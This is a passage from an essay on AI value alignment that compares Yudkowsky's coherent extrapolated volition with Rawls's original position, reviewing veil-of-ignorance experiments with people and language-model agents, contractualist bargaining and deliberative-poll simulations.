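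Yudkowsky argues that the AI should do less when people partly disagree. If people agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent them from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with the toppings. If two people want different juices and the AI can bring only one, it should look for a juice that both like or, failing that, one that the first likes and the second doesn't mind.

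This works well for pizza, because people can each order their own, but less well for land. Suppose half of humanity would want large estates broken up and the other half would not. If the AI leaves the matter alone because their wishes don't cohere, the present owners keep the land.

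## From 2020: the original position applied to AI and run on language models

Yudkowsky needed people's wishes to converge before an AI could act on them. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, assumes they won't. He argues that even if someone discovered the true moral theory, they could not prove it to everybody else, and an AI that enforced it would impose it on people who reasonably disagree. He therefore looks for a fair way to choose an AI's principles. One of his three suggestions is to ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. The others are to start from values that different cultures already share, such as human rights, or to combine people's views by voting or some other rule.

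Gabriel, who works at the AI company DeepMind, mentions CEV only in a footnote, as another proposal that needs a rule for combining views. He also doubts that it is enough for an AI to do what a person would want if they were rational and informed, because, as Hume held, a rational and informed person can still want to hurt people.

Rawls's readers worked through the original position as a thought experiment, and since at least the 1980s social scientists have run versions of it with paid volunteers. More recently, researchers have asked volunteers to choose principles for an AI, and have used language models as the parties. Using language models this way makes the original position more like the computation Yudkowsky had in mind.

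### Principles for a machine

The parties in Gabriel's version choose rules for AI systems without knowing who they are or what they believe. He expects the rules to vary, because an assistant that works for one person raises different questions from a system that helps run hospitals. Some principles would probably apply to both. The parties would want AI to be safe and would rule out actions that benefit nobody. More tentatively, he thinks they would want people to keep some control over AI and would oppose large gaps between those who gain from it and those who lose. Under the strongest version of this last principle, an AI would count as aligned only if it benefited the world's worst-off people.

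This is a much smaller task than extrapolating everything people value. The parties don't have to decide whether the villager should keep her day of rest to agree that an AI must not deceive her.

It also differs from choosing principles for the basic structure. According to *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, philosophers disagree about whether the basic structure includes only institutions with legal force or also private corporations. An AI that decides who receives welfare payments is plausibly part of it on either view, but an assistant that books restaurants probably isn't.

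Applying the original position to a single AI system weakens Rawls's argument for caution. He defended maximin partly because the parties' whole lives were at stake, and much less is at stake in choosing a rule for a restaurant-booking assistant. Judging one system at a time also makes it unclear who counts as worst off. If a hospital's AI gives priority to the worst off, a rich man with a broken hip may be the worst off in the ward but among the best off in the country. Rawls's principle compares people's prospects under all their institutions together, so it doesn't determine the man's place in the queue.

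### The tree harvest

Gabriel later helped to test the veil on people. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, recruited 2,508 people living in the United Kingdom for five online studies, and analysed the 2,101 who passed a test of whether they had understood the task. Each person joined a group of four that harvested trees for a small bonus, with an AI assistant to help. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of four fields, which ranged from sparse to dense. (The other three players were bots, though in most of the studies the researchers presented them as human.)

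Each participant chose the assistant's principle. The assistant could either collect as many trees as possible, which meant working in the dense fields, or help the players who started out worst off. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, and the rest learned it only afterwards.

In the first study, with 239 people, the veil multiplied the odds of choosing to help the worst off by 9.3. The sample was small, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 to 37.6. Two larger studies, with about 890 people each, gave odds ratios of 2.6 and 2.2, which are better estimates. If half of the people who know their field would choose to help the worst off, an odds ratio of 2.6 means that 72% would do so behind the veil.

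The effect persisted in a study where the researchers told people they were playing with bots (odds ratio 4.5). It was no longer clear when the researchers labeled the principles only "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed their results in bar charts. The veil seems to change what people choose only when the principles are described in words.

People behind the veil also mentioned fairness more often when they explained their choices. In the first study, these mentions accounted for about 51% of the variation in their choices, compared with 6.5% for their attitudes to risk and even less for their politics. They gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have used fairness to explain a choice they had made out of caution.

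If the explanation is right, it doesn't quite fit Rawls's account, in which the parties look after their own interests without caring about fairness, and the veil makes the result fair. The volunteers seem to have taken their ignorance as a reminder to be fair, so the studies are better evidence about readers who try out the original position than about the parties inside it.

The researchers then randomly assigned each person a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst off and gained from it would now lose by it. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept to their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Weidinger and colleagues connect this result with reflective equilibrium.

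Part of the gap probably comes from who was in each group. A person who knew that their field was sparse may have chosen to help sparse fields because they benefited, and would naturally switch when given a dense one. The extra round was also hypothetical, so nobody lost money by keeping to a principle. The study took about eleven minutes, which left little time to adjust principles and judgments to each other.

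None of this could confirm or refute Rawls's derivation, because he stipulated the parties' motives. The volunteers also knew their religion and politics, and they could assume that each field was about equally likely, which is closer to Harsanyi's device. Data can test what defenders of the veil claim about real people, though Weidinger and colleagues accept that it cannot settle which principles are right. The studies give good evidence that even a thin veil makes people favour themselves less, and weaker evidence that people stand by the result once they learn their position.

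### Thirty-three groups of agents

The volunteers had only two principles to choose from, and people with more options often prefer a mixture of principles. In an earlier experiment, Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer asked groups of five students to agree on one of four rules for distributing income before they knew which income class they would be in. Only one of the 34 groups chose the rule closest to Rawls's, which makes the lowest income as high as possible. Twenty-three chose the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum.

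In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) repeated this with groups of AI agents, which were language models told to act as college students. The agents had names, imaginary bank balances and limited memories. They spoke in turn and then voted by secret ballot. The main runs used Google's Gemini 2.5 models. Others used Chinese models, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, or American ones from OpenAI and xAI. A further set varied the language of the prompts.

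| Groups | Highest minimum | Highest average | Average with a minimum | Average with limited inequality | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1 | 1 | 23 | 2 | 7 |
| Gemini agents | 0 | 1 | 29 | 0 | 3 |
| Chinese models | 14 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 4 |
| American models | 4 | 2 | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| English prompts | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 4 |
| Mandarin prompts | 1 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 6 |
| Spanish prompts | 0 | 0 | 17 | 2 | 15 |

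The agents favoured the same rule as the students. But almost half the groups of Chinese models chose to maximise the minimum, and almost half the groups with Spanish prompts failed to agree. Rawls never had to specify what language his parties speak. Deck and colleagues caution that developers will soon replace these models, and that the study shows that such details matter but not why.

They also warn against "translation hacking", adjusting the details until the agents give the answer one wants. Yudkowsky feared that programmers would do this by trying one procedure after another. Three sets of models and three languages make nine combinations. Someone who ran all nine and published only their favourite would have log₂ 9, or about 3.2, bits of influence over the result, twice what Yudkowsky would allow.

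Agreement between agents is also weak evidence if they are all the same model. Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, had language models draft constitutions for a community of AI agents, without a veil of ignorance. In each of 40 sessions, a single family of models played every character, including an Idealist, a Pragmatist and a Libertarian. Every session produced a ban on "digital slavery". Elsewhere the families differed. One devoted half of its clauses to freedom of thought and expression, while another devoted 12%.

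Rawls's parties also reason alike, but he decides what they all want and know. When one model plays every character, any bias it has from training shapes every vote in the same way. The drafts also contained few protections for humans unless the task mentioned humans, so whoever writes the prompt may decide whom the agents consider.

### A chooser with no childhood

A language model has no class, sex or religion of its own to forget. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) suggests that this could bring it closer to Rawls's imagined chooser than a human being, who cannot forget a lifetime of being rich or poor. He calls the model's perspective a "view from everywhere" because training fills it with descriptions of a great many identities instead of taking identities away, as Rawls does. In his abstract he promises data comparing people with models before and after fine-tuning, but he names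 no models and reports no results in the draft. The paper is valuable mainly for its proposed tests and its warnings.

Neuman lists four possible sources of an answer that sounds impartial. The model may be reasoning as Rawls's parties would, averaging the views in its training text, repeating the outlook of the educated English speakers who wrote much of that text, or using the inclusive language that developers reward. Developers do try to shape what models value. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues set out the values that Anthropic intends its model Claude to have, and state that the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour.

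To separate these explanations, Neuman would compare a model's choices when it has no assigned identity, when the prompt says it is rich or poor, and when the prompt says it doesn't know which it will be. He would also test whether the choices change when invented groups, called the Orins, Belans and Taves, get familiar names. They might well change. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), models had to decide whether to trust reports from people described in different ways. When they declined to trust a report, they cited the person's protected identity if the label was the Spanish "indígena" but not if it was "Indigenous".

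A prompt can also fail to stop a model from using information it has been given. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) had models play characters in scenes that included information the characters could not perceive. The models often used it, at a net rate of about 75 percentage points for speech out of earshot and 72 for private messages. An experimenter can avoid this problem by never assigning the model a position. But the problem would matter to anyone who wanted a model to play the villager and then choose without using the information about her faith.

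Having no interests is also not clearly an advantage for a party, because the veil works by turning self-interest into concern for every position in society. A model with nothing to gain is more like Adam Smith's impartial spectator, an informed onlooker with no stake. Neuman adds that a model acting as an agent with long-term goals may acquire something like a stake. The veil would then also have to hide whether the chooser is a human or an AI.

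Models are also trained on Rawls and his critics. If a model chooses his two principles and gives his reasons, it may only be repeating *A Theory of Justice*, which would not be independent support for the principles. Models don't always follow him, though. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) gave several then-current models goods to divide, without a veil of ignorance. They did not put the worst off first, and often preferred divisions in which nobody would rather have someone else's share.

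A model's answer can also vary too little with the wording. People think campaigning to release rightly convicted prisoners is much less moral than campaigning to release wrongly convicted ones. The four models in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) rated the two campaigns about the same. Newer models may do better. But a model that misses such a difference is poorly suited to judging principles that may differ by one clause.

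### Simulated bargains

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, want AI systems to use hypothetical agreements in everyday decisions. An AI would follow a rule in ordinary cases, and simulate a negotiation between the people affected when the case is unusual or the stakes are high. They mention a choice behind a veil as another possible method. In their formal version, the ideal arrangement *x* is the one that maximizes the product of everyone's gains:

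Δ*u*₁(*x*) × Δ*u*₂(*x*) × … × Δ*u*ₙ(*x*)

Each term measures how much better off a person is than they would be without cooperating.

A computer can work out this contract, but the parties bargain without a veil of ignorance. Suppose the landowner and his labourers can harvest 100 sacks of grain together. He could harvest 60 without them, and they would have none without him. If he receives *x* sacks, and each sack is worth the same to everyone, the product of the two sides' gains is (*x* − 60)(100 − *x*), which is largest when *x* is 80. He gets four fifths of the harvest because he would do better than the labourers without an agreement, which is the threat advantage Rawls wanted the veil to remove.

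Levine and colleagues tested their idea on 240 cases that an AI agent might meet, such as whether to open an unreachable colleague's protected file without permission. Models that simulated a bargain matched the answer key almost perfectly, but the researchers had written the key themselves. The test shows that models can follow this kind of reasoning when prompted, but not what the colleague would have agreed to.

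### Predictions that people can check

Simulating a bargain between particular people requires predicting what they would accept, and CEV would also require predicting how their views would change. Most existing systems attempt the easier task of predicting judgments people already hold, which is not extrapolation. Delphi, an early one, learned from 1.75 million moral judgments, mostly by educated Americans working online. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), critics objected that its makers presented it as a future source of moral judgment, when it only represented the judgments in its data. Attempts to simulate opinion polls also predict existing views, and *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) lists mixed results for them.

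Deliberative polls come closer to extrapolation. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) explains, the political scientist James Fishkin developed them in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and resources to consider it. Organizers poll a representative sample, give it information and a chance to discuss the issue, and then poll it again. This is like "knew more" and "thought faster" on a very small scale. The second poll records the changed views of real people, so researchers can check a prediction against it.

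The results so far are poor. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) compared how people and personas played by language models changed after receiving balanced information. People became less hostile to the opposing political party, but the personas played by GPT-5.1 became more hostile. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) built agents from the profiles of people who took part in a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll. The agents did not reproduce the panel's initial opinions or the way those opinions changed.

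Yudkowsky imagined a far more capable AI, perhaps with a complete readout of Fred's brain, so these failures don't show that CEV is impossible. But they suggest that an AI should not act on what a Korean voter would think after fifty years of growth if it can't predict what she will think after one deliberative poll. Passing this minimum test would show only that the AI can extrapolate over a short period.

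### When someone runs the original position

Philosophers could always define the original position badly or reason from it badly. When a language model does the reasoning, the mistake may come from its training text, and a critic won't find it by reading Rawls's description of the parties. Hidden bias was a more serious worry for CEV than for Rawls, but running the original position on a language model raises much of the same worry. Designers can also easily rerun the model until they like the answer.

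The complaint that CEV gives people a conclusion without the reasons applies to a language model only if someone treats the model's verdict as the justification. If the model writes out an argument for a principle, anyone can examine it, and its quality doesn't depend on whether a person or a machine wrote it. But telling a woman who would do better under another rule that 29 of 33 groups of agents chose this one gives her no reason to accept it. Dworkin doubted that a choice people might have made in ignorance could bind them once they know who they are, and his objection is stronger when the agents made the choice instead.

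Many of the other objections to extrapolation still don't apply, because a run under Rawls's conditions doesn't predict what any particular person would want. Nobody has to decide whether the chooser is still Fred, or whether someone who has lived both as a believer and as a sceptic could compare the two lives. Fanatics can't bargain for the punishment of heretics. If a model gambles in a way that Rawls's conditions rule out, Rawls could reply that it has misapplied them, as a careless reader might. But if only the runs that match his derivation count as correct, they add nothing to it. A run is more useful for a question he never considered, such as what rules the parties would choose for a hospital's AI, though a person still has to check the reasoning.

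The protection also disappears once a researcher puts simulated versions of real people into the procedure. The result then depends on how accurate the simulations are, as it does in CEV. Neuman warns that a government would be practising "technocratic ventriloquism" if it consulted such simulations instead of the affected community.

A company that ran the original position on a language model and built the result into a widely used AI would go further than Rawls, who only offered an argument, and its users could reasonably ask who had consented. Gabriel thinks voting can supply what a hypothetical choice lacks, because it shows that people have endorsed the principles and also that the principles are justified. The objection about consent is less serious here than against CEV as long as users can vote the rules down or switch to another company's AI.
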